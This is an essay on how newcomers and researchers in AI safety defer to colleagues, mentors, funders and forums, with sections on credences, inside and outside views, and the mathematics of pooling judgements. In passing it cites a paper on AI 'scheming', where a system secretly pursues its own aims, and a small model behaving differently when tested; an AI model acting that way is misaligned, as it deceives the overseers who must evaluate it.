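# Deference to Consensus in AI Safety, and When to Override One's Own Judgement

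## What deference is, and who defers to whom in AI safety

Deference means adopting another person's view on a question instead of keeping one's own independent view or forming one. People commonly defer to experts about antibiotics and boiler repairs. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, people also defer to others on the field's basic questions, including when powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and which research is worth doing. They have disagreed for years about how much of this deference is sensible.

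Suppose a newcomer reads the arguments for expecting AI to match human experts at nearly all tasks within ten years. (Estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called AI timelines.) The newcomer examines the arguments fairly carefully and finds them weak, but everyone whose judgement the newcomer respects accepts the conclusion, and several of them have studied the matter for years. The newcomer must decide what to believe and also what to do, which may determine whether to take a job now or begin a five-year doctorate. The two answers can differ, because a person can doubt a forecast and still think it prudent to plan for it.

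Newcomers get stuck on whom to defer to. One of them, writing in *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026), saw little chance of forming a more accurate view than well-known forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, and so decided to defer. But deferring to the pooled forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is quite different from deferring to the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky or to the median machine-learning professor. Half joking, the writer considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. The writer later gave up the idea, having decided that reasoning about whom to trust had become a way to feel rigorous without ever forming a view.

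### The community and its questions

Most of the people such a newcomer respects belong to one small community. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. Some work on safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at independent non-profits, such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which tests frontier models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a close-knit group of like-minded donors pays for training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet. Much of the community's discussion takes place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

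The AI safety community grew out of two movements. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or effort, and they took up AI risk early. Rationalists, who gather around LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a central figure among rationalists. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings with bringing them into the field.

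A small community with a few famous thinkers would produce some deference whatever it studied, but the subject matter of AI safety adds a good deal more. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, points out that a person has time to become expert in almost any small set of questions, but not in most of the questions that matter to them. Someone choosing a research project in AI safety needs some view on timelines, on how training shapes a model's goals, on what governments are likely to do, and on whether the project would help even if it succeeded. Feedback is also slow. A mathematician can find out within a week that a proof is faulty, while a forecaster who gives even odds of some capability by 2034 may have to wait until 2034 to learn the outcome. New results arrive in the meantime, but people disagree about what they imply for the forecast.

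Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, objected in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's essay that lack of time is a weaker excuse for deferring than it seems. Nobody can master every question in life, Dai argued, but someone about to spend a career on AI risk could surely master its central strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions would take a career by itself, and that a beginner certainly could not master them. That seems right about beginners but less convincing about people ten years into the work. Benson-Tilsen had also been telling newer colleagues since 2016 to stop trying so hard to defer.

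### Two reasons for deferring

In 2022 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished two reasons people defer. They may think someone else is in a position to know better, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis. He called this epistemic deferring. Or they may be expected, formally or socially, to go along with someone's view, as when an employee puts up a fire alarm because the boss wants it there. He called this deferring to authority.

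The case for epistemic deferring is that, on most questions, one can find someone whose judgement would be better than one's own if they had the same facts. Deferring is therefore correct to the extent that one wants accuracy above all else and is willing to make the effort to get that person's judgement. In AI safety, both conditions often hold only in part. A trainee wants to learn as well as to be right, and people learn faster by testing their own models against the world. The expert may have only half an hour, which is too little time to understand the trainee's situation or give a detailed answer. In the extreme case, the trainee guesses from an old blog post what the expert would say, and follows that. Cotton-Barratt recommended that people in the early stages of learning a subject defer epistemically if the subject has agreed measures of progress, but held back from recommending it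 where such measures are missing, as in choosing which world problems to work on. Much of AI safety strategy also seems to lack such measures.

Deferring to authority, by contrast, lets many people carry out one plan. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruists were too reluctant to do this. An organisation that won't ask its staff to follow a plan they doubt tends to press them to believe in it instead, which coordinates them less well and does more harm to their judgement. Deference to authority is also easy to confuse with deference to expertise, because a manager often both knows more than the staff and has the authority to direct them. For example, a team lead says "we are assuming short timelines this year", and by the end of the year the team believes in short timelines, though nobody has offered an argument for them.

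Several things resemble deference, including learning from testimony. If an engineer tells a friend at another institute that a model cheated on a test, and the friend believes it, the friend has learned from testimony and can use the engineer's observation as evidence in their own reasoning. If the engineer instead says that current safety methods will fail, and the friend simply adopts that verdict, the friend has deferred. Both cases involve trust. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls reductionists, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable before believing even a simple report.

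Obedience concerns only what a person does. A researcher who runs an evaluation because a manager ordered it, while thinking it a waste of computing time, has obeyed without changing their mind. Deferring to authority often amounts to no more than this. Conformity of speech concerns what a person says. A researcher who privately expects powerful AI in thirty years may say "ten, probably" because their colleagues do. Benson-Tilsen finds something similar in conversations about reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. People who have never thought about it repeat what they take to be society's verdict and then, embarrassed to have no reasons of their own, make some up. Benson-Tilsen considers following the verdict quite proper in many such cases, but the invented reasons do harm by making the consensus look better founded than it is. Coordination does not require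 belief. Workshop participants can agree to plan as if human-level AI will arrive in 2030, and drop the assumption when they go home.

### Credences with and without other people

To say how far somebody has deferred, we need a way to state how strongly they believe something. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. AI timelines usually consist of several credences. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

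An independent impression is the credence a person reaches from the evidence and arguments alone, before counting what others believe. An all-things-considered belief is the credence they reach after counting others' beliefs too. Gregory Lewis (2017) gives the standard illustration in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After each has learned all of the other's reasons, Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. They are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally likely to be right about this question. Lewis concludes that both should move to the midpoint, 0.6, because neither has reason to think their own judgement is more reliable. Adam can then truthfully report a credence of 0.8 by his own lights and 0.6 all things considered. According to the forum entry *Independent impression*, Claire Zabel pointed out that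 Lewis's two phrases match the terms "independent impression" and "all-things-considered belief", which others had arrived at separately.

The same calculation shows how little a newcomer's view can move the group's estimate. Suppose the newcomer, after careful reading, independently puts the probability of expert-level AI within ten years at 0.2, while four respected colleagues each put it at 0.8. If all five are peers and their views get equal weight, the average is 0.68, which is 0.12 lower than it would be without the newcomer.

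Michel Croce notes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that how two people should resolve a disagreement depends largely on the epistemic position each was in before it arose, so it matters whether they are peers. Peerhood also depends on the question, so two researchers may be peers on what a given network has learned but far from peers on what the US Congress will do. It is hard to establish who is whose peer on AI timelines, because nobody has a long record of forecasts whose dates have passed.

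An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* and the discussion below it, Sam Clarke (2022) explained that a person who changes their mind because they find a colleague's reasoning persuasive has not deferred. They defer when they give weight to the fact that the colleague believes something, and to how trustworthy the colleague seems, without engaging with the reasoning. One reader doubted that people can tell which of these they are doing. Someone who hears "AI is so many years away, for the following technical reasons" may think they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. The reasons have usually been filtered too, since speakers seldom volunteer the best counterarguments. This worry seems well founded, and it makes even a sincere report of an independent impression somewhat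 uncertain.

People also use "deference" for changes in belief of different sizes. Another reader of Clarke's post distinguished adopting someone's credence from shifting towards it, and both from treating the person's confidence as evidence for the claim. These can move a belief in opposite directions. A newcomer at 0.95 who adopts an expert's 0.8 becomes less confident of the claim, but would become more confident by treating the expert's confidence as evidence for it. Adam's move from 0.8 to 0.6 is partial deference, as most real cases probably are.

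### Inside and outside views

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" also cause trouble, because they had a settled meaning in forecasting before this community borrowed them. An inside view is a prediction based on the details of the case, and an outside view is a prediction based on a base rate, the record of similar cases. To estimate how long a team will need to write a curriculum, a forecaster taking the inside view studies the team and its plan, while one taking the outside view looks up how long earlier teams took. The forum entry *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo for the distinction.

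In AI safety, "inside view" has come to mean a worked-out model of one's own that supports a conclusion without relying on anyone's authority, and "outside view" often means going by what other people think. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo listed from memory what people had called by each name in hundreds of conversations. His "outside view" list included base rates, trend extrapolation, the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction, and deference to the many. His "inside view" list included deference to the few, as in "the people I trust most on this". Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines was on both lists. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" still involved base rates, and he complained that the good record of base-rate forecasting was giving people unearned confidence in the other methods.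 He proposed dropping both terms.

The community still uses the terms "inside view" and "outside view", so it helps to ask which sense a speaker intends. In the forecasting sense, a newcomer who looks up how often past predictions of rapid technical change came true is taking an outside view. The newcomer isn't deferring to anyone, and the result belongs in their independent impression. An independent impression also differs from an inside view in the community's sense, because a person can have an impression, such as a hunch that an event has a probability of 0.3, without a worked-out model behind it.

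### Whose views people adopt

Clarke suspected that few people who state a timeline have formed it independently, and that everything the community knows on the subject might come from something like ten people, a number he gave only as an example. One reader recalled a similar case from 2018, when more than a dozen people told this reader that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and gave as their reason that clever people they trusted had said so. The reader asked some of those clever people, who had heard it from other clever people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so deferring to him didn't make anyone less accurate, but a listener would have been wrong to count a dozen independent judgements. For the newcomer at 0.2, if three of the four colleagues at 0.8 are only repeating the fourth, there are two independent estimates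 instead of five, and the equal-weight average falls from 0.68 to 0.5.

Clarke surveyed the post's readers on whom they deferred to most on timelines, and 91 people answered. The most common answers were themselves and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next. The sample was self-selected, and the number who said they relied on their own view may be too high because having one carries some prestige in this community. Cotra later wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who had more practical experience with the newest systems.

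Yudkowsky's influence extends well beyond timelines. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel discussed a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's early death as nearly certain. The post contained little substantial argument, and Garfinkel could not imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as large an effect. When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, he would explain how it might one day help people set the values of an AI system. The explanation was true, but he now wishes he had first said, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that".

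## How newcomers and researchers take on the community's views

Most people pick up the community's views without deliberately choosing to defer, while taking a course, looking for a job, working for a mentor, applying for a grant or reading a forum.

### Courses and career advice

Newcomers often start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs such courses, has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for work in it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. A course presents the field's standard questions and arguments along with its conclusions, but participants may accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes this happening in reading groups, where some people skim the texts and others notice that they are confused but believe the conclusions anyway.

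Newcomers at this stage can't fail a reading group, so the main risk of disagreeing is embarrassment. That risk may have grown over the years. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) recalled that in 2015 the effective altruists at Stanford spent much of their time arguing about the movement's basic claims, and that most of them doubted its organisations by default. The student groups he met five years later seemed less sceptical. He thought this was largely because the movement had come to present itself more consistently, whereas in 2015 its members had disagreed so much about what to do that they obviously couldn't all be right. This is one person's impression, and he was unsure of it.

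Career advice passes on a ranking of problems and jobs. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their work, rates problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and runs a job board sorted by problem. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the AI safety community, said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the board now listed AI jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. She also argued that AI safety was no longer neglected. Someone who takes a job because of its place in the ranking has accepted 80,000 Hours' judgement of how important, tractable and neglected the problem is.

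The programmes open to newcomers may also differ from what the community's leaders would recommend. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argues that the available programmes steer young people towards research, although 25 leading effective altruists said in a survey that they considered leadership, policy expertise and media work more neglected. A newcomer who chooses from the available fellowships may therefore wrongly believe that they are following the consensus.

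People who arrive with views formed elsewhere seem to get less help. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and consulting, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Such people are also the newcomers best placed to disagree, because they have another profession that they can compare the field with and return to.

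### Mentors and funders

Mentors have more influence than courses because they choose whom to teach. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors for a project of about three months. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the *Summer 2026* cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows per mentor has fallen from more than four to 1.2, and no single mentor now shapes much of a cohort. But many of the mentors work for the same few employers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

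*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists 527 alumni, and MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If that share held for all 527, about 395 alumni would work in these areas, compared with roughly 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety in 2025. The two counts differ in date and definition, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a substantial minority of the field has been through MATS.

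Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applicants first fill in a general form. Those who advance then face some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they applied to, according to *Applying to MATS*. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model, selects in two stages. For summer 2026, he planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online trial and keep some of them, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

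Mentors pass on a sense of which questions are good, which is harder to notice and argue with than an opinion. They can also favor like-minded applicants without rejecting anyone for disagreeing, because they will probably see more research promise in applicants who find the mentor's own questions exciting.

Funders pass on their views about which projects are worth funding. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians entering the field, names four funders: Coefficient Giving, CAIF, SFF and the UK's AI Security Institute. Public funding agencies in the United States have shown little interest in alignment research, so an applicant whom these few funders turn down may have no other source of money. Researchers therefore risk more by disagreeing with a funder than with a reading group, because they could lose the project.

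A preference for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the computations inside a network, may have spread this way. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the same incentives more cheerfully in 2024: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." If these accounts of the incentives are right, the number of people doing the research is poor evidence of its value, though neither account shows that the research is bad.

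### Forums

On LessWrong, moderators read every new member's first contribution before it appears. Members then vote on posts and comments. Writers lose visibility when a post is unpopular, while those whose contributions are popular gain karma, a score that gives their own votes more weight. The more selective Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that doing alignment work for a living is not enough. Newcomers to these forums thus learn which arguments need answering and what a respectable argument looks like.

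The community's choice of subject has still changed under this system. *From Paperclips to Bombs* classified 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Attention moved from abstract risks, such as a superintelligence pursuing a badly chosen goal, towards tangible ones, such as criminals using current models to write malware. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the change did not come from one camp driving out another. However, the classifier measured what people wrote about, which doesn't show whether the forum became more accepting of dissent.

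### The community from outside

Ahmed's remarks about career advice draw on *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study she published in 2024 with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and others. The researchers began in 2022 with projects supported by the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, had set up shortly before his exchange went bankrupt. They interviewed people in the field and examined the community's writing, concentrating on online community-building (including forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

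Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that effective altruists, AI safety researchers and people concerned with human extinction had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, recruitment and research support each other. Recruits, mostly from computing, mathematics and related subjects, read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They post work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where the ideas reach people who have never visited the forums. Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest. She had also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community.

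A newcomer who looks to the press for a second opinion on a forum's views may find the same people there. In *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed told UCLA DataX that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms.

The study describes well how beliefs spread, but it cannot show how many of them people hold out of deference. People persuaded by good arguments would also share a reading list. The study has no comparison group, so it is hard to say whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. It also started from one effective altruist's grants, which probably made effective altruism look more central than another starting point would have. The editors of the journal issue that published the study told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI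 and the Consolidation of Power*, that the issue's contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Several of those contributors were prominent critics of the community.

Other evidence better supports the view that the community is separate from other researchers than the view that its members agree. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms such as discrimination, mostly collaborate within their own groups. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts a standard list of questions and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. A newcomer can therefore hear a lot of disagreement without hearing from anyone outside the community.

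Transformer, reporting from much closer to the community, describes similar habits and gives more of the reasons for them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, said that strangers' applications needed extra vetting, so it was easier to take someone he already knew. Transformer also cites a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper warned that a small, overlapping group of researchers had written most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and might over-interpret their results as researchers on ape language had done fifty years earlier.

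Defenders of the community's informal networks argue that a young field could not have waited for universities to take it seriously. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models appear so often. People who expect human-level AI within two years have little patience for journals, and close personal ties let them share results immediately.

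Avoiding journals is also ordinary behaviour in computing. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and a neighbouring field. The interviewees described posting papers before peer review as a norm, and attributed this to the volume of papers, the fear of being beaten to a result and poor reviewing.

Speed is a good reason for skipping journals, but it does not explain why so few people read the work, since an outsider can criticise a preprint within a day. Krueger once collected the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. One was that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Two others had little to do with speed: they didn't know how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

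Little independent checking seems to have replaced peer review. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations seriously. When few people replicate results, newcomers have to rely more on what colleagues think of a paper, which gives them another reason to defer.

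### The pressure to have a view of one's own

People in the same community also urge newcomers to form what they call an inside view. Nanda took this advice to heart. In his talk *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, he recalls thinking that he had to find the "one true agenda" before he graduated. The search caused him so much stress that he almost gave up on AI safety.

Nanda now considers a complete inside view impossible. Forecasting AI timelines from first principles would require understanding economics, computer hardware, international relations, finance, deep learning and politics, and people who have studied these for much longer still disagree. He thinks it equally ridiculous to believe that AI safety matters purely because Yudkowsky says so. There is a continuum between the two, and people move along it by breaking a large claim into smaller ones and examining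 those. Nanda found that he could do good research long before he had moved far along it.

He explains why with an example in which ten good researchers hold ten incompatible views and a newcomer can't tell which is right. The newcomer's all-things-considered belief should give each view a credence of 0.1. But a newcomer who divides their time among all ten agendas will learn none of them properly. They may accomplish something if they pick one and work as if it were right, even though the chance that it is right is still only one in ten. Research thus requires a person to commit to an agenda, which they can do without believing that it is probably correct.

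Nanda separates research skill from being right about what matters, so his claim is narrower than it may sound. A person can do technically excellent work on an agenda that does nothing to reduce the danger. His own career shows that someone with an incomplete inside view can do good research, but not that the people he relied on for the rest were right about what matters. His success may also be unrepresentative, because people who deferred to a mentor, spent years on a dead end and left the field are less likely to give talks about their experience.

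In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) proposed that people should defer less as they learn more. His first example, John, has read one book on effective altruism, has a settled career, and gives 10% of his income to charities that a specialist evaluator recommends. Savoie thinks John is right to defer. Sally has spent several hundred hours on the subject, works for an effective altruist organisation, and knows of good projects that others have missed. She investigates a couple of them but still gives her money to professional grantmakers, because they know even more. Savoie considers this a real loss, since Sally could have found something the grantmakers had overlooked.

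Kokotajlo replied that effective altruists might not defer more than law students or other groups, and might only be more open about it. Another reader answered that they still deferred a lot by their own professed standards, and Kokotajlo agreed. The philosopher Stefan Schubert thought that many effective altruists deferred too little. In response, Savoie named two projects as examples of valuable work that experienced people had advised against. One was FTX, which went bankrupt five months later. Savoie would presumably accept that people experienced enough to judge for themselves can still be wrong, and Sally's neglected projects might have been neglected for good reasons.

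### Marking the steps taken on faith

Shlegeris's advice suits people who can't work everything out themselves but don't want to take it all on trust. He compares the argument that first convinced him of the value of AI safety research to a proof sketch, which indicates why a theorem ought to be true without supplying the details. The argument was roughly that superintelligence would be a very big deal and nobody knows how to give it a good goal, so it might be valuable to find out. He later saw gaps in this argument. For example, it might be impossible to do useful work before knowing what technology the system would use. Ten years on, he still accepted the conclusion, but he thought he had been mistaken in not noticing that he had only a sketch.

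Shlegeris recommends knowing where the "sorrys" are in one's own beliefs. The term comes from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the program will treat that step as proved and check the rest. Similarly, a person can go on believing a conclusion when one of the steps is "because Nick Bostrom says so", but if they know that step is there, they know what sort of news ought to change their mind.

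Take a newcomer who has concluded "I should do interpretability research". An honest map of the reasoning might look like this.

| Step | The newcomer's grounds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably match human experts within my working life | Read the main arguments and followed most of them | Several years with little progress |
| Such a system could have harmful goals that its makers did not intend | Followed one argument, but cannot answer the objections | Training that reliably produces the intended goals |
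| Tests of its behaviour would miss some of those goals | Saw a small model behave differently when tested | Behavioural tests that catch every deliberately planted goal |
| Interpretability will reveal them in the largest models soon enough | Sorry: my mentor thinks so | Methods that work on small models and fail on large ones |
| Developers will act on what it reveals | Sorry: never thought about it | A company releasing a model despite a clear warning |
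| I would do more good here than in policy or testing | Sorry: this is the programme that accepted me | Better results from a trial project elsewhere |

A newcomer who reads in Transformer that Google DeepMind is pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability can use the map to see that the news affects the fourth step but not the first three. The newcomer can then ask the mentor a specific question about that step. Hendrycks's complaint about Anthropic and its grantmakers also affects the fourth step, but differently. If he is right, the mentor's confidence is weaker evidence than it seemed, though the methods may still work. Without a map, the newcomer would know only that some impressive people like interpretability and others don't.

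The map also makes overconfidence easier to see. If the newcomer gives each step a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.26. A one-in-four chance of helping with a very large problem may still be a good reason to choose a career. Shlegeris also warns against basing a real-life decision on one long calculation, and prefers to weigh many separate arguments. For example, interpretability might help find ordinary faults even if the second step were false.

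A map of the arguments helps only if people can admit which parts they don't understand. Shlegeris worried about a culture in which people are embarrassed to say that they don't follow the accepted arguments, and also about one that treats anyone who trusts a respected colleague as a chump. He wanted people to be able to question a step in an argument without seeming to rebel against its conclusion. He also remarked that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in effective altruism. The researcher Richard Ngo replied that they will have worse opinions on any question where the whole movement is wrong, and that nobody inside will notice. A newcomer who fills every gap by asking senior members has no protection against these shared errors.

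### What a copied opinion lacks

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen accepted that deference often makes sense but listed its dangers. His first objection is that people who copy an opinion don't get the detail behind it, so they can't act on it well or update it correctly. For example, an experienced researcher might think interpretability is promising because one method seems to work better as models grow. If the method then fails on a larger model, the researcher knows that the case for interpretability has weakened. A newcomer who copied only "interpretability is promising" may not recognise that the failure is relevant. The newcomer also has no way to choose between two interpretability projects without knowing which kind is promising.

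He also thinks that deference makes people less motivated to learn. They find it discouraging to work on something when they cannot see for themselves why it is good. And if they will defer whatever they find out, they have little reason to investigate, so they stop looking and bring less new information to the group.

Copying can also go wrong because people guess what others believe from what they do. A newcomer who sees a respected safety researcher join an AI company might conclude that the researcher trusts the company. But the researcher may have joined because they distrust it and hope to restrain it. If the company's public optimism is partly for show, the newcomer may adopt a belief that nobody at the company holds.

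One reader replied that relying on others, despite its drawbacks, saves enormous effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they rely on mainstream thinkers and avoid contrarians. Another, who agreed with Benson-Tilsen, suggested deferring to others about what is worth investigating but using one's own judgement about the answer. The second approach seems better for someone choosing a research topic, because a mentor's surprising confidence then becomes a reason to spend a week examining the evidence.

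Newcomers can avoid many of these harms on their own. They can ask what would change the mentor's mind, which recovers some of the missing detail, and ask why the researcher joined the company instead of guessing. Benson-Tilsen recommends that people keep track of whether they are believing someone's report, inferring a belief from that person's actions or imitating a pose, and that they give substantial weight in decisions to what they can see for themselves. The loss of motivation is harder to fix with such techniques, though Nanda's experience suggests that it eases as people do the work and develop their own views.

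The remaining harms fall on the community as a whole. When many people defer, they tend to make the same mistakes, promising ideas go unexplored, and funders rely on reputation, which leaves room for hype and fraud. A newcomer who thinks independently reduces these harms only a little, and perhaps not at all if mentors and funders choose someone with more familiar ideas instead. Mentors and funders could do more by taking on a few people whose views of the field differ from their own.

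## The argument for following the consensus

The harms of copying give people reasons to think for themselves, but Lewis argues that those who do usually end up with less accurate beliefs. He holds that, in virtually all cases, the balance of opinion among a person's epistemic peers and superiors should dominate that person's credence, and that the person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer. This view is called modest epistemology.

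Hardly anyone rejects the weakest form of the argument for following the consensus. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday, but sees every neighbour's bin on the pavement on Tuesday morning, should doubt they have the right day. Lewis thinks people should treat hard questions the same way. A student may leave an introductory economics course with a seemingly decisive argument against minimum wages. Professional economists all know that argument and still disagree, so Lewis thinks the student should be undecided, however good the argument seems. He exempts matters on which a person has no relevant peers, such as whether their own desk is yellow, and most questions of personal taste.

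The argument has three premises:

1. On the question at hand, other people are as well placed as you are, or better.
2. Finding your own reasoning persuasive does not set you apart, because they find theirs persuasive too.
3. Equally reliable indicators deserve equal weight.

If all three are true, your credence should follow the balance of everyone's credences, including your own, with extra weight for people who are better placed to judge.

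Lewis uses an outsider, Oliver, to show why. Oliver never sees the tree that Adam and Beatrice are arguing about. He knows only that their credences are 0.8 and 0.4 and that they are equally reliable. Over ten thousand such trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by taking the midpoint than by leaning towards either of them. Adam knows everything Oliver knows, plus his own reasons, which concern the shape of the leaves. But his 0.8 is already based on those reasons. If he takes the midpoint and then moves back towards 0.8 because of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice.

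### Why many judgements usually beat one

Suppose N people estimate the number of sweets in a jar, and each estimate equals the true number plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of the estimates has variance Nσ² and the mean has variance σ²/N. The typical error of the mean is therefore σ/√N. If ten people are each typically off by 100 sweets, their mean is typically off by about 32. Halving the error requires four times as many people.

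The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result for yes-or-no questions in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is about 0.65, compared with 0.6 for a single voter. Larger groups are even more likely to be right, provided that each member is right more than half the time.

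| Number of people | Typical error of their mean | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.58σ | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 0.30σ | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 0.10σ | 98% | 2% |

The 98% figure applies before anyone has counted the votes. After the count, the chance that the majority is right depends heavily on its size. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the majority has only a 60% chance of being right after a vote of 51 to 50, but about a 99% chance after a vote of 56 to 45. A bare majority of experts is therefore weak support for a view, even when the experts are numerous and independent.

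Both results depend on people's errors being independent, but AI forecasters who have learned from one another make correlated errors. Adding more people also doesn't remove an error that they all share.

### Why honest reasoners should not agree to disagree

A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) seems to support a stronger conclusion, that lasting disagreement is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Aumann considered two people with the same prior, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. He proved that if their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence and do not reveal it. Common knowledge means that each knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

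Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it a 1/3 chance. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 1/2.

Now suppose that each tosses four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets three tails. Their credences are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other's credence is based on, and each may at first give more weight to their own. If they keep announcing their revised credences, they will keep revising them until they match.

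The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. In every one of them, the first person's credence is q₁. Someone with the same prior who knew only that one of these situations was the real one would therefore also have credence q₁, since an average of credences that all equal q₁ is q₁. The same reasoning applied to the second person gives q₂. The same prior and the same information can yield only one credence, so q₁ = q₂.

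Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, as Aumann shows with an example that uses four equally likely situations. One person, Nora, learns whether the real situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. The other, Karl, learns only whether it is the fourth. The claim they are judging is true in the first and fourth situations, and the real situation is the first. Nora's credence is 1/2 and Karl's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Karl can't tell whether Nora knows his credence. If he announces it, she learns that he has ruled out the fourth situation. If she then repeats her 1/2, he can rule out the third, because in that situation she would have dropped to 0. He then moves to 1/2, and they agree.

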